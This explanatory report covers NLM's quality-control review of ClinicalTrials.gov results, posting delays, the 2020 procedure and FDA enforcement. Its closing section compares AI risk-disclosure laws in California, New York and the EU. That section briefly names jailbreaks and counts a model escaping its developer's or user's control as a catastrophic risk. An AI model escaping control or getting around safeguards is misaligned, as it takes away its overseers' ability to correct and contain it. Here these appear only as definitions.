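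Those last figures come from the few trials that could be compared, so they are not an error rate for the whole database. FDA reviewers concentrate on the outcomes that matter for the agency's decision, and they often add up harms across several trials. Still, serious adverse events were among the hardest results to verify here, even though they were the most complete part of the posted records in the comparison with journals, at 99%.

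Congress's 2007 pilot project was meant to compare submissions with documents like these. Judging by Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues, this check would have worked quite well for the main results of approved drugs. It would have missed most of the secondary outcomes and most of the harms unless the checkers could also use the FDA's unpublished files.

These records may also be better than average because the companies knew that the FDA had the underlying data. A false figure in the public database was therefore riskier than it would have been for a trial nobody else had examined. NLM funded the study and employed some of its authors, but the comparison uses public documents that others can look up.

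An accurate trial record can still mislead readers about a treatment. Woloshin and his colleagues told Outsourcing-Pharma that FDA reviewers sometimes questioned a trial's design, for example because the comparison treatment was unsuitable or given at the wrong dose. Accurate figures from such a trial could make the new drug look better than it was, and the posted tables would not mention the reviewers' objection.

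### Whether readers can use the results

A record can be complete, consistent and true but still be of little use to its reader. Many trials aim to show that one treatment is better than another, so a reader will want to know how large the difference is and whether chance could explain it. *Reporting of statistically significant results at ClinicalTrials.gov* covers 2,823 completed trials of this kind with results posted by June 2015. Half of them reported only the separate results for each group, without an estimate of the difference or a p-value, a standard measure of how surprising the result would be if the treatments were equally good. Most patients can't calculate these figures from the group results, although a statistician often can.

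Zarin and colleagues examined 700 results records for their 2011 article and found that 24% of the trials reported results for 90% or less of their participants. An NLM reviewer could check the counts, but also could not tell whether the missing participants would have changed the result.

Researchers who want to combine trials face inconsistencies that cannot be seen in any single record. Cahan and Anand (2017), in *Second thoughts on the final rule*, examined the baseline tables of 16,660 trials and found 178 formats for age and 49 for gender. The trials used 8,161 baseline measures, and 85% of those appeared only once in the database. An NLM reviewer could have found each table clear, because the reviewer's job was to read one record at a time, not to make it match the others.

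For the general public, the most obvious question about a trial is whether it worked. The Drug Information Association, a professional body for people who develop medicines, published an assessment of how well the site answers this question. DIA Global Forum's *Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that only 16% of the trial listings discussed whether the trial had met its main goal, and none did so in plain language. This is largely because NLM chose to keep conclusions out of the tables.

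## Held until corrected: waiting times, 2015 to 2019

Before 2020, one major issue generally kept a trial's entire results record off the public site until the submitter dealt with it. Two-thirds of the first submissions in the summer of 2015 had at least one major issue, so most results went back to the submitter at least once before appearing there.

None of this made the submitter late. According to guidance from the National Cancer Institute, the part of NIH that funds cancer research, results count as submitted for the deadline once they go to NLM. For some trials, staff of the institute's Cancer Therapy Evaluation Program check the results first. If NLM then asks for revisions, the program checks the revised results too, so a correction can wait for review at both the program and NLM.

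Suppose the blood pressure company finished its trial on March 1, 2017, and submitted its results on March 1, 2018, the last day allowed. If the well-being table has the three faults described earlier, NLM returns the whole record, so the blood pressure results and the stroke in the placebo group stay hidden along with the questionnaire. Fixing only two of the faults would lead to another round of review, and fixing all three might too, if a new reviewer noticed something else.

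### What the public could see

While a record was moving between the submitter and NLM, its results tab on the public site read "Results Submitted". *About the Results Database* gives two possible reasons for the label: NLM had not finished its review, or the sponsor or investigator was still addressing NLM's comments. The tab also listed the dates when the submitter sent in the results and when NLM returned them.

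A doctor who looked up the blood pressure trial could therefore work out whether the sponsor or the reviewers had to act next, and how many times the reviewers had returned the record. She could not see the results or the reviewers' comments, so she could not tell whether the problem was an unnamed questionnaire or an impossible count of deaths.

The label still let outsiders tell which sponsors had reported, because the tab read "No Results Posted" if a sponsor had sent nothing. But outsiders learned equally little about the drug in both cases.

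### Section 11.64 and the 30-day limit

The Final Rule, which took effect in January 2017, set deadlines for corrections (42 CFR 11.64). The responsible party must correct or address every fault in a notice from NIH within 25 calendar days, or within 15 if the notice concerns the trial's registration. The same deadlines apply when the responsible party discovers an error that NLM had not flagged.

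However, the duty to fix self-discovered errors ends once all the required results are in and the submitter has dealt with every notice from NLM. Suppose the blood pressure company learned after that date that it had typed a fall of 9 points instead of 6. On a plain reading, section 11.64 would no longer require it to correct the figure. The company would be unwise to leave the error, because another section still forbids false information and passing the review is no defense. But it would have no deadline for correcting it, and by then the remaining errors are mostly ones that a reviewer can't see.

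Section 11.64 does not require NIH to wait for any of these corrections before posting results. It sets a deadline for the submitter to respond to NLM, while the Act and the Final Rule separately give NIH 30 days to post the results of an applicable clinical trial. Keyes, Mayo-Wilson and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Time From Submission of Johns Hopkins University Trial Results to Posting* that NIH had to post within 30 days of the first submission, whether or not it had comments. At that point, NIH had no process for posting records that failed quality control review.

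The possible defense mentioned earlier, that a faulty record was never submitted in accordance with the Act, would also mean that the sponsor hadn't met its own deadline. A company that reported on the last permitted day would then be breaking the law because of a wrong unit of measurement. For the sponsor's deadline, the National Cancer Institute treats the day a record is released to NLM as the day of submission, and it seems that NIH's 30 days should start on the same day.

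The Act doesn't tell NIH to hide false or misleading results, though Congress wanted a check on quality and did not want the site to carry such results. That purpose is a better defense of holding results until they are corrected, but Congress's remedy for a false submission was a notice on the trial's public entry, which makes sense only if the entry is already public.

In *Updated Quality Control and Posting Procedures* (2020), NLM acknowledged a duty to post submitted results within 30 days. The document answers submitters' questions about the system that, for many applicable trials, replaced holding results until they were corrected.

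Holding results did not raise this legal problem for every trial on the site, because the Act's 30-day limit doesn't cover results that sponsors submit voluntarily or trials that must report only under NIH's separate policy. That policy requires trials funded by NIH to report results even if they are not applicable clinical trials, as long as the researchers applied for the grant on or after January 18, 2017.

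### How the delay adds up

Two figures are enough for a rough estimate of the wait. Zarin and colleagues reported in 2013 that NLM generally processed a results record within 30 days, and the Final Rule allows 25 days for each set of corrections. A record that needs *n* review cycles goes through *n* reviews and *n* − 1 rounds of correction. If both sides use all their time, the wait in days is

30*n* + 25(*n* − 1) = 55*n* − 25.

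| Review cycles | Days with NLM | Days with the submitter | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 2 | 60 | 25 | 85 |
| 3 | 90 | 50 | 140 |

On this schedule, NLM returns the blood pressure company's record on March 31, the company resubmits it on April 25, and NLM accepts it on May 25. If the record needs a third cycle, NLM accepts it on July 19. The company has met every deadline, but NIH should have posted the results on March 31, the day NLM first returned them.

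A returned record could still meet the 30-day limit if two reviews and a correction fitted into that time, which might happen when the fault was simple and the submitter answered quickly. But if the submitter took the full 25 days allowed, NLM would have only five days left for both reviews.

In the table, three cycles include 90 days of review by NLM, plus another 50 if the company uses all its time to respond. More reviewers would shorten the first wait, but only better submissions or faster answers would shorten the second. Keyes and colleagues therefore divided the days to posting between NIH and the university when they studied results that Johns Hopkins University's schools of medicine and nursing submitted in 2017 and 2018. They also recorded the number of submission cycles.

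### A checklist at Johns Hopkins

Johns Hopkins is a useful case because it was trying hard to comply. In June 2016, its School of Medicine set up a central program for trial registration and reporting. *2097 Johns Hopkins School of Medicine ClinicalTrials.gov Program challenges and successes* (Keyes, Atri and Nuamah, 2018) reports that late results then fell from 111 to 9, while the number of records grew from 852 to 971. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *A Perfect Score* (2019) describes the university as one of the first academic medical centers in the country to comply fully with the reporting law.

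Many of the results that were submitted then failed NLM's review. The program's staff made a checklist from NLM's published criteria and the major comments they had received, and used it to review every record before it left the university. *Addressing the quality of submissions to ClinicalTrials.gov for registration and results posting* (Tetteh, Nuamah and Keyes, 2020) compares the records submitted before and after the checklist was introduced.

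| Results submissions | Before the checklist | After the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 44 | 22 |
| Passed at the first attempt | 5 (11%) | 9 (41%) |
| Average review cycles | 2.23 | 1.64 |
| Average days in review | 115.8 | 39.3 |
| Applicable or probably applicable trials posted within 30 days | 3 of 30 (10%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |

("Probably applicable" trials are those that ClinicalTrials.gov identifies as likely to fall under the reporting law.)

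Before the checklist, the public waited about four months on average for results that the university had already submitted. The law gives sponsors a year after the completion date to submit results, so this wait adds almost a third to that time. The average probably overstates the typical wait. The standard deviation was 129 days, larger than the average, and no wait can be shorter than zero, so a few very long waits must have pulled the average up.

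The checklist seems to have helped, but the results samples are small. With 17 trials, the 8 posted on time are compatible with an underlying rate between about 26% and 69%. The university's registrations are a larger sample. Before the checklist, 48 of 107 passed at the first attempt, and afterwards 83 of 104 did. Their average time in review fell from 18.9 days to 2.1. A registration is much simpler than a results record, so this doesn't settle how well the checklist works for results, but it makes chance an unlikely explanation.

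Other things may have changed along with the checklist, since the program was young and its staff were gaining experience. The three authors were also evaluating a tool from their own program. Johns Hopkins might have improved somewhat anyway because it started from a low point. Its first-attempt success rate for results was 11%, while Tetteh and colleagues put the rate for the whole site at less than 25%.

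Fewer cycles can't explain the whole fall in waiting time. The formula above gives about 98 days for 2.23 cycles and 65 days for 1.64, a fall of a third, while the observed average fell by two-thirds. Cycles must also have become shorter. Perhaps the remaining faults were easier to fix, or one side was working faster. The disappearance of a few extreme cases could also explain much of the change.

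Checking a record before submission also takes time, which days in review do not include. If the university's staff spent three weeks on a record before sending it, readers waited those three weeks too, though NLM's figures would look better. The one-year deadline limits this delay, because a record held too long at the university becomes late.

The university had a dedicated staff and a good compliance record, but even with the checklist, 9 of its 17 covered trials missed the 30-day limit for NIH to post results. In both periods, slightly fewer trials were posted within 30 days than had passed at the first attempt, as one would expect if a single return usually used up the 30 days.

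### Should a faulty record wait?

The argument for holding results under the old rule is that readers never saw errors NLM already knew about. A correction rarely reaches everyone who saw the mistake. If NLM had posted the depression trial as submitted, with average scores of about 30 on a scale that supposedly ended at 7, a researcher comparing several drugs might have copied the scores and never come back for the revised description. Patients and their families, who were a large part of the site's audience, were probably less likely than a researcher to notice that anything was wrong.

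How much holding results protected readers depends on the kind of fault. The reviewers worked from the same tables that readers would later see, so an attentive reader could also have found many of the faults. An impossible figure, such as a 121% response rate, is less likely to deceive people than a plausible wrong one, but plausible wrong figures passed review, so holding did nothing about them. Readers lacked the reviewers' comments, which NLM could have posted beside the tables.

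But a single wrong unit or unexplained scale held up the entire record, including the table of harms. In the blood pressure trial, the counts of strokes and dizziness could be correct and still be held for 85 days because a questionnaire was not named. Readers often could not find the results in a journal instead, because half of the trials that Riveros and colleagues sampled had no article.

It is hard to know how much harm the waiting did. For many trials, three months probably changed nothing, because one more set of results seldom alters how doctors prescribe. Waiting would do the most harm when a trial had found an unexpected safety problem, and outsiders could not identify such a trial while its tables were hidden. NLM's reviewers could see the reported harms, but judging their importance was not part of their job.

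Holding records until they were corrected also gave some submitters less reason to hurry than others. A company with good results would want them public and would correct its record promptly, but a company with bad results had already met its deadline by submitting, and every unanswered comment kept those results unpublished for longer. Carelessness or confusion could explain why companies so often failed to act on NLM's comments. Even so, holding rewarded a company with something to hide for answering slowly, and the 25-day deadline did little to offset that unless someone enforced it.

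As a compromise, ClinicalTrials.gov could have posted the sound tables and held only the faulty ones. This would have worked for an unnamed questionnaire, which affects one outcome, but less well when parts of a record contradict each other. If the adverse events table lists 54 people at risk on placebo and the participant flow table lists 50, a reviewer may not know which table to hold. Internal inconsistency was one of the most common major issues in 2015, so this problem would have come up often.

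The reviews were also far from the largest cause of missing results. Science examined more than 4,700 trials whose results should have been public under the Final Rule. As of September 25, 2019, 30 of the 184 sponsors with at least five trials due had never met a deadline. Those 30 had reported no results for 67% of their trials, and their overdue trials averaged 268 days late, more than twice the average time in review at Johns Hopkins before the checklist. Ending the hold would have helped only with trials whose sponsors had submitted results, but NIH could remove that delay without waiting for anyone to comply.

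For applicable clinical trials, the argument for releasing results before they are corrected seems stronger than the argument for holding them. Holding results often delayed posting beyond the legal limit, and a visible warning could have protected readers from most of the faults that reviewers were able to find. The arguments are more evenly matched for results that a sponsor has no duty to report, because no legal deadline applies and a sponsor that expects NLM to publish its mistakes may decide not to submit anything.

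## Posting with the faults shown, and enforcement, 2020 to 2026

In January 2020, NLM stopped holding faulty results for one group of trials. It now posts those results within 30 days of submission, even if the submitter still has major issues to correct, and it marks the faults for readers. According to *Top Questions About the Updated Quality Control and Posting Procedures for ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), a sheet of answers for submitters, the procedure covers a trial that meets all of these conditions:

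- It is an applicable clinical trial.
- It started on or after January 18, 2017, the day the Final Rule took effect.
- The responsible party first submitted its results on or after January 1, 2020.

NLM reviews the record, posts it with the major comments, and emails the submitter when the comments are ready. The submitter has no chance to fix the faults before the record is posted. A company that reports before its deadline gets no extra time, because the 30 days run from the day it submits.

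In its 2016 explanation of the Final Rule, the government read the Act as setting a fixed interval between submission and posting, and said it would post results even if the review was unfinished. NLM did not begin doing so until 2020. According to *Updated Quality Control and Posting Procedures*, a set of slides from October 2019, staff had prepared by changing how they wrote comments so that submitters could tell major issues from advisory ones, updating the review criteria and sharing figures on common faults. NLM also reported that it had reached its staffing goals and "eliminated results backlog", but gave no figures for either claim.

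### What a reader sees

Suppose the blood pressure company had instead started its trial in September 2018 and submitted its results on January 18, 2020, with the same three faults in the well-being table. We can follow this record through the new procedure because NLM's slides use that submission date in a mock-up of it.

On February 17, the thirtieth day, NLM posts the results. Readers can see every table, including those showing the fall in blood pressure and the stroke in the placebo group. A notice at the top, headed "Quality Control Review Has Not Concluded", says that NLM must post the results anyway and that the sponsor is responsible for meeting the review criteria. Brief standard comments mark what looks wrong.

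NLM's example is a table that sorts 29 participants by an unexplained "Performance Status" score. The public comment under the table begins "Information about the scale used in this measure appears to be missing". The submitter sees a longer version that lists what to add. NLM keeps those details and all advisory comments private.

In the mock-up, the submitter sends a revised record on March 10. Readers go on seeing the faulty version until NLM has reviewed the new one, which it then posts with comments on any faults that remain. Once a version has no major issues, NLM posts it without comments and moves the earlier versions to the archive, where anyone can still open them. The results tab lists the dates of each review cycle and links to the versions with comments. (These were illustrations, and NLM warned that the wording on the live site might differ.)

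Under the older rule, this record would have stayed hidden for about 85 days if both sides had used all their time. If the company had never corrected it, NLM would never have posted it. Now the public waits 30 days in either case.

The public comments are more useful for some faults than for others. A reader who learns that a scale is missing knows not to interpret the scores. But a reader who sees a comment that the participant numbers look inconsistent can't tell whether 54 or 50 is wrong, and NLM doesn't know either. If the company had typed 1.4 instead of 4.1 for the placebo group, that figure might have no warning on a page where other entries do, and some readers would probably assume that NLM had checked it. NLM tries to prevent this with a statement on the results tab that its staff do not verify the information's scientific validity.

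For the trials it covers, the procedure also prevents companies from hiding bad results by leaving review comments unanswered. But companies with good results have lost one reason to make corrections quickly, because they no longer have to correct a record before the public can read it. How quickly companies make corrections overall depends partly on how much they mind public comments on details such as a unit of measure.

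### Trials that still wait

For all other trials, NLM still holds results until the submitter has dealt with the major issues. These include applicable clinical trials that started before January 18, 2017, and trials whose results first reached NLM before 2020. They also include trials outside the reporting law, such as an NIH-funded study of a talking therapy that has to report only because of NIH's own policy, and trials whose sponsors submit results voluntarily.

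The original blood pressure trial is one of these. It finished on March 1, 2017, after 12 weeks of treatment, so it must have started in 2016. If the company had never named its questionnaire, none of the trial's results would be public even now.

The start date is the oddest condition, because the Act's 30-day clause applies to applicable clinical trials whenever they began. In its slides, NLM describes the legal duty in the same general terms but applies the new procedure only to newer trials, which it calls the "initial" scope. Posting within 30 days therefore fixed the legal problem for newer trials but seems to have left it in place for older ones.

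At first, most of the trials were older ones. DeVito and Goldacre, in *Evaluation of compliance with legal requirements under the FDA Amendments Act 2007*, downloaded the whole database on January 18, 2021, and found 8,863 trials whose results were due under the Final Rule. Of these, 5,484 (62%) had started before the rule took effect. Many had already reported, but any that had not would get the older treatment. The share of older trials should have fallen since, as newer trials finish and old ones drop out of the queue.

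### What the auditors found

In August 2022, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, published an audit titled *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Ensure That All Clinical Trial Results Were Reported* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2022). The audit covered all 72 NIH-funded trials whose results were due in 2019 or 2020 under both federal law and NIH policy. NIH's own scientists had run half of the trials, and outside institutions had run the other half.

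NIH posted the results it received promptly but did badly at making researchers submit them. Researchers had submitted results for 35 trials on time and 12 late, and had submitted none for the other 25. NIH posted all 47 sets of results within 30 days, taking 14 days on average.

Perfect compliance is surprising, given that only 8 of 17 covered trials at Johns Hopkins met the 30-day limit, even with a checklist. The 2020 procedure may explain part of the difference, since NIH can now meet the limit with a record that still has faults. But some of the 47 were probably submitted in 2019, under the older rule. The auditors don't say which submission date they used for a record that NLM had returned. If they counted from the final, corrected version, almost any wait would look short. They also say that NLM posts results after completing its review, which was no longer true of all trials by 2020.

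The 47 trials are not typical of the database either. NIH's own scientists had run 31 of them, and none came from a company acting alone. The audit is good evidence that NIH was not holding back finished records. It is weaker evidence about the time from first submission to posting, and it doesn't cover how long researchers took to correct the faults in their submissions.

### How many results are waiting

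DeVito and Goldacre's download also gives a count of roughly 650 unfinished reviews. Of the 8,863 trials due to report, 6,099 had reported results, but only 5,449 had completed quality control and had full results on the site.

| Due trials on January 18, 2021 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Results submitted, review complete | 5,449 | 61% |
| Results submitted, review not complete | 650 | 7% |
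| No results submitted | 2,764 | 31% |

The last two numbers come from subtracting the published figures. The 650 may include trials whose tables readers could already see with comments attached, because some of those trials would have met the conditions for the 2020 procedure. It leaves out results that NLM still holds from trials the reporting law doesn't cover.

DeVito and Goldacre give no ages for these 650 records. A few hundred from the previous month would be normal for a review that takes up to 30 days, but a few hundred from 2018 would mean that many submitters had given up. Their count is also almost six years old, and NLM gave neither a total nor an age distribution when it claimed in 2019 to have eliminated the backlog. Someone could build a current age distribution from the public site, because a held record shows when the submitter sent its results and when NLM returned them.

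The FDA's figure of 29.6% counts overdue trials with no results submitted, so it corresponds to the last row of the table, where the share was 31% in January 2021. We can't conclude from these similar figures that little has changed in five years, because each depends on how the analyst decides which trials the law covers. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial results* (2026) reports that a widely used independent tracker puts the share of missing results at only 21.5%. TranspariMED, which campaigns for the reporting of trial results, blames the law itself for the difficulty of deciding which trials are covered, since the FDA has to search each trial's files to find out.

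### Who prepares the records, and with what

NLM can shorten its own part of the wait, but the quality of a record depends on who prepares it, and submitters have very different resources. *Information Submission Panel*, an undated set of slides from an NLM public meeting, compares three of them. Johns Hopkins had more than 1,800 records and the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff. The University of Rochester Medical Center had 546 records and one person who spent a tenth of their time on them. The drug company Merck had 12 employees and 18 contractors, though they also handled redaction and data sharing.

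At Merck, a second medical writer checked each record for accuracy against the trial's protocol and study report, which NLM can't do. That check could catch a company's error, such as typing a fall of 9 points when its report gave 6. The person at Rochester had no comparable second reader. Merck's team also kept a log of NLM's major comments and discussed them every week, so that the writers could learn from one another's mistakes.

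Researchers also blamed the website, telling the inspector general's auditors that it was hard to use, that its format did not match the one they had used to propose their trials, and that adding data to some fields could overwrite existing data.

A language model could do some of the retyping. Baluguri and Anderson (2026), in *Retrieval-enhanced drafting of ClinicalTrials.gov data elements from clinical protocols*, tested a system called ChatCT on 29 finished trials at the University of California, Davis. It finds the relevant passages in a trial's protocol and gives them to a GPT-4 model, along with ClinicalTrials.gov's formatting rules for one part of the record. Compliance with those rules ranged from 57% for study descriptions to 91% for study design, and was 79% for outcome measures. Some drafts lost marks because they called a trial "double-blind" in a sentence instead of entering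 the expected term in the masking field.

ChatCT drafts registrations, not results, so it would not have prevented a reported response rate of 121%. It might help indirectly, since outcome measures carry over from the registration into the results tables. But Baluguri and Anderson tested whether the drafts resembled what people had already entered, and whether each outcome had a title, a description and a time frame. An outcome on an unexplained scale could pass both tests and still receive a major comment from NLM. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may do better.

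### When nobody corrects the record

NLM can keep sending comments, but it can't fine anyone. If the blood pressure company ignores them, enforcement falls to the FDA, which usually begins by sending a Preliminary Notice of Noncompliance, or Pre-Notice. According to FDA's *Pre-Notices for Potential Noncompliance*, this letter describes a possible violation and asks the recipient to correct it within 30 days. The FDA then looks at the record again. It may drop the matter, for example if the company no longer exists, or send a Notice of Noncompliance if it decides the company broke the law.

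The company then has another 30 days to correct the violation. After that, the law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for all the violations in a single proceeding, plus up to $10,000 for each further day until the company corrects the violation. A company that waited 100 days beyond the second deadline could owe up to $1.01 million. The actual ceiling is higher because the government raises these amounts every year with inflation. The FDA can also seek an injunction or a criminal prosecution.

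In practice, the FDA has used very little of this authority. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) counts 232 Pre-Notices since 2013 and 8 Notices of Noncompliance since 2021. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page also lists 8 notices and shows no penalty for any of them. The FDA sent two more notices in October 2026, to Duchesnay and Addex Pharma (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting*), which brings the total to at least ten. TranspariMED's article, last updated on November 2, 2026, reports that the FDA has never imposed a fine.

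| Recipient | Pre-Notice | Notice of Noncompliance | Response letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleron Pharma | July 2020 | April 2021 | December 2021 |
| Accuitis | October 2020 | July 2021 | May 2022 |
| Andrey Petrikovets | July 2020 | August 2021 | December 2021 |
| Ocugen | July 2021 | April 2022 | August 2022 |
| Light Sciences Oncology | February 2022 | July 2023 | November 2023 |
| FADOI Foundation | September 2023 | December 2024 | September 2025 |
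| Mezzion Pharma | December 2023 | January 2026 | none listed |
| Gina Mantia-Smaldone | December 2024 | no date listed | none listed |
| Addex Pharma | July 2025 | October 2026 | not yet known |
| Duchesnay | March 2026 | October 2026 | not yet known |

In a Pre-Notice, the FDA asks for action within 30 days, but it took 7 to 25 months to follow one with a notice. In the six cases with a response letter, that letter came three and a half to ten months after the notice. The FDA told the FADOI Foundation, an Italian research body, that the foundation appeared to have addressed the issues in the notice. Notices seem to lead to compliance eventually, even without a fine.

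Few cases get that far, possibly because most recipients of a Pre-Notice comply. UAEM (Universities Allied for Essential Medicines), a campaign group that has petitioned the FDA to impose fines, obtained NIH documents that it interprets as showing that NIH knows Pre-Notices bring rapid compliance. The FDA may also not pursue the recipients who don't comply, but its list of Pre-Notices doesn't record how each case ended. One Pre-Notice may not be enough to keep a company compliant. The list shows that CytoDyn received them in 2022 and 2025, and Vanda Pharmaceuticals in 2020 and 2025, each time about different trials.

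The FDA has become more active. RAPS's *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov* describes 58 Pre-Notices that researchers obtained for 2013 to April 2021, or roughly 8 a year. If that set was complete, the FDA has since sent about 35 a year, which is still few for a problem that involves thousands of trials.

NIH can withhold the next grant payment from researchers who don't report results, which is a stronger penalty than a fine, but the inspector general's auditors found that it hadn't done so. An NIH official said that restricting funds would affect the whole institution, so NIH preferred to work with university staff. In 21 of the 37 audited trials with late or missing results, the responsible party began a new NIH-funded trial before reporting the old one. NIH agreed to improve, and described a system that automatically checks a researcher's compliance at each progress report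 and blocks the next award until the researcher has fixed the problem.

### The messages of March 30, 2026

On March 30, 2026, the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. The number of recipients was more than nine times the number of Pre-Notices the FDA had sent since 2013. The messages were reminders with no formal legal effect, and an FDA spokesperson told RAPS they were outreach to promote voluntary compliance.

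According to the FDA's press release, some recipients had apparently not submitted required results, and others "may have not completed" NLM's quality control review. The FDA thus expressly told submitters that it was also concerned with unfinished reviews. Wicks and Clissold, who write on FDA law, advised responsible parties to check that they had submitted their results and addressed all of NLM's comments.

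It is less clear whether many of the messages concerned unfinished reviews. In an email quoted by TranspariMED, the FDA later told the magazine *Undark* that it had searched for trials that were more than a year past their completion date and "had not yet submitted results". That search should have missed trials stuck in review, because their results had been submitted. The FDA may have been simplifying, or it may have counted results as missing until NLM finished reviewing them. Trials under review are easily counted that way. DeVito and Goldacre's article describes 3,414 due trials as not having submitted results, but that total adds up only if it includes the 650 whose reviews were unfinished.

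Till Bruckner, who founded TranspariMED, expected the messages to bring in hundreds of missing results, because similar nudges from regulators in Europe had worked. His group had proposed the idea to the FDA, so he was not a neutral judge. Christopher Morten of New York University, the main force behind UAEM's petition for fines, worried that the effort might be "more symbolic than substantive". Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania wanted the FDA to go straight to fines.

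Part of this disagreement depends on why results go unreported. Wicks and Clissold see some deliberate concealment but more often find missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion about who was supposed to report. A reminder can fix those problems. It would do little about a company that has decided to withhold its results, and an automated email that threatens no penalty may even reassure that company. TranspariMED plans to request the list of recipients and count the results that arrive from the 3,000 trials, which would help settle the disagreement.

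### Whether an unfinished review is enough

The FDA has not fined anyone, so no fine has rested on an unfinished review. The three notices with known grounds were all for failing to submit results. Morgan Lewis' *Clinicaltrials.gov* (2025), a law firm's commentary, gives this reason for the FADOI Foundation's notice, and Russo gives it for Duchesnay's and Addex's. The FDA's table of notices doesn't give the grounds for each one, so one of the other seven could have begun with an unanswered comment.

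In a closer case, the FDA sent a Pre-Notice in December 2025 to Peter Hendricks of the University of Alabama at Birmingham about a trial of psilocybin for cocaine use. The FDA acknowledged that someone had entered results in the PRS as recently as that September but had not finished submitting them, and it ruled that these "preliminary steps" did not count as submission. It sounds like nobody had released the record to NLM, in which case no reviewer had seen it, and it was not as far along as a record that NLM has reviewed and returned.

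It is unclear whether the FDA could act against a company that submitted on time and then ignored every comment. The FDA can issue a notice only if a company failed to register a trial, failed to submit required information, or knowingly submitted false or misleading information, and not finishing the review is none of these. The company could argue that it submitted its results on the day it released them to NLM, which is how the National Cancer Institute reads the deadline.

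The FDA could reasonably answer that the Final Rule requires a submitter to correct or address each fault within 25 days, and that its letter to Hendricks treated a failure to submit information required by that rule as a violation in itself. This argument works well for a missing description of a scale, because the record still lacks required information. It works less well for an impossible number, but there the FDA could use the ban on false information. Once NLM has told a company that 121% of its patients can't have responded, the company will find it hard to claim that it didn't know.

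The FDA would gain more from threatening penalties for some trials than for others. If a trial meets the 2020 conditions, the public can already read its results, and a penalty would only make the company correct the faults in them. For an applicable trial that started in 2016, NLM still keeps the whole record off the site, so threatening a penalty over one unexplained scale could get every table in the record posted.

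## What AI developers must publish about severe risks, and who checks it, 2025 to 2026

An AI developer publishes the account of its model's risks on its own website without going through a government office first, whereas a company that has to report a drug trial sends its results to NLM, which publishes them.

An AI risk summary is a developer's published summary of how it assessed the severe risks from a model and what it found. It is often part of a longer document called a system card, model card or model report.

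### What a reader finds in a system card

Much of a system card has little to do with catastrophes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has chapters on the model's training, content it should refuse to produce, and health. It also covers mental health conversations with simulated users and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

The part on severe risks mostly reports tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Many of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks. Anthropic's report on its Claude Opus 4 model, for instance, includes a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes this report and two others in detail.

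Readers can't reliably tell whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one just by comparing their system cards. In August 2026, OpenAI published updated results for its GPT-5.6 Sol model, with new scores for an earlier model in the same table. It warned that scores from older system cards were generally not comparable with these because its graders, datasets and policies change over time. Two cards may therefore give different scores for what looks like the same test without either being wrong.

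### California, New York and the European Union

California enacted SB 53 on September 29, 2025. New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Most of the wording on risk summaries is the same in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California law, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

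Both laws cover "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and require risk summaries only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model does this by helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

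The European Union's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Developers can meet those duties by following a code of practice from July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and developers can show compliance by other means, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. Developers who sign must give the EU's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before putting a model on the market, as the law firm BCLP explains.

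| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | EU AI Act, for developers who sign the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must it contain? | Summaries of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and other steps taken under the developer's own safety framework | The same four items | How the developer identified, analyzed and reduced systemic risks |
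| Who receives it? | Anyone who visits the developer's website | Anyone who visits the developer's website | The AI Office |
| Is it public? | Yes, but the developer may redact it | Yes, but the developer may redact it | Giving it to the AI Office does not make it public |
| Does an official check its form? | No official has this duty, before or after publication | No official has this duty, but a new office can make rules | Not as a separate step, but the AI Office can assess compliance |
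| Who can demand a correction? | Nobody directly; the attorney general can sue | Nobody directly; the attorney general can sue | The European Commission could press for one with its enforcement powers |

California's legislature declared in SB 53 that reporting should be "mandatory, standardized, and objective". The law makes reporting mandatory but does little to standardize it. A large developer has to summarize four things, but the law sets no format or level of detail. The law encourages developers to follow industry best practices but does not require them to. A California Assembly committee analysis called this a "very light-touch approach". Trial sponsors have much less freedom, because they have to fill in named fields and give a unit for every number.

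The summaries must also cover risk assessments made under the developer's own framework, the document describing how it handles catastrophic risks. If the framework is vague, nobody can tell whether the developer did what it had planned. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. A trial registration would have a similar problem if it listed the main outcome as "anxiety" and left the scale to be chosen later.

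### Which officials read what

Both states have an office that reads some safety documents. California's Office of Emergency Services must review reports of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. Large developers also have to send it summaries of the risks from using their models inside the company, usually every three months. Those summaries are confidential, and SB 53 requires the office to protect them but doesn't require it to check them. The law gives the office no role in the public summaries.

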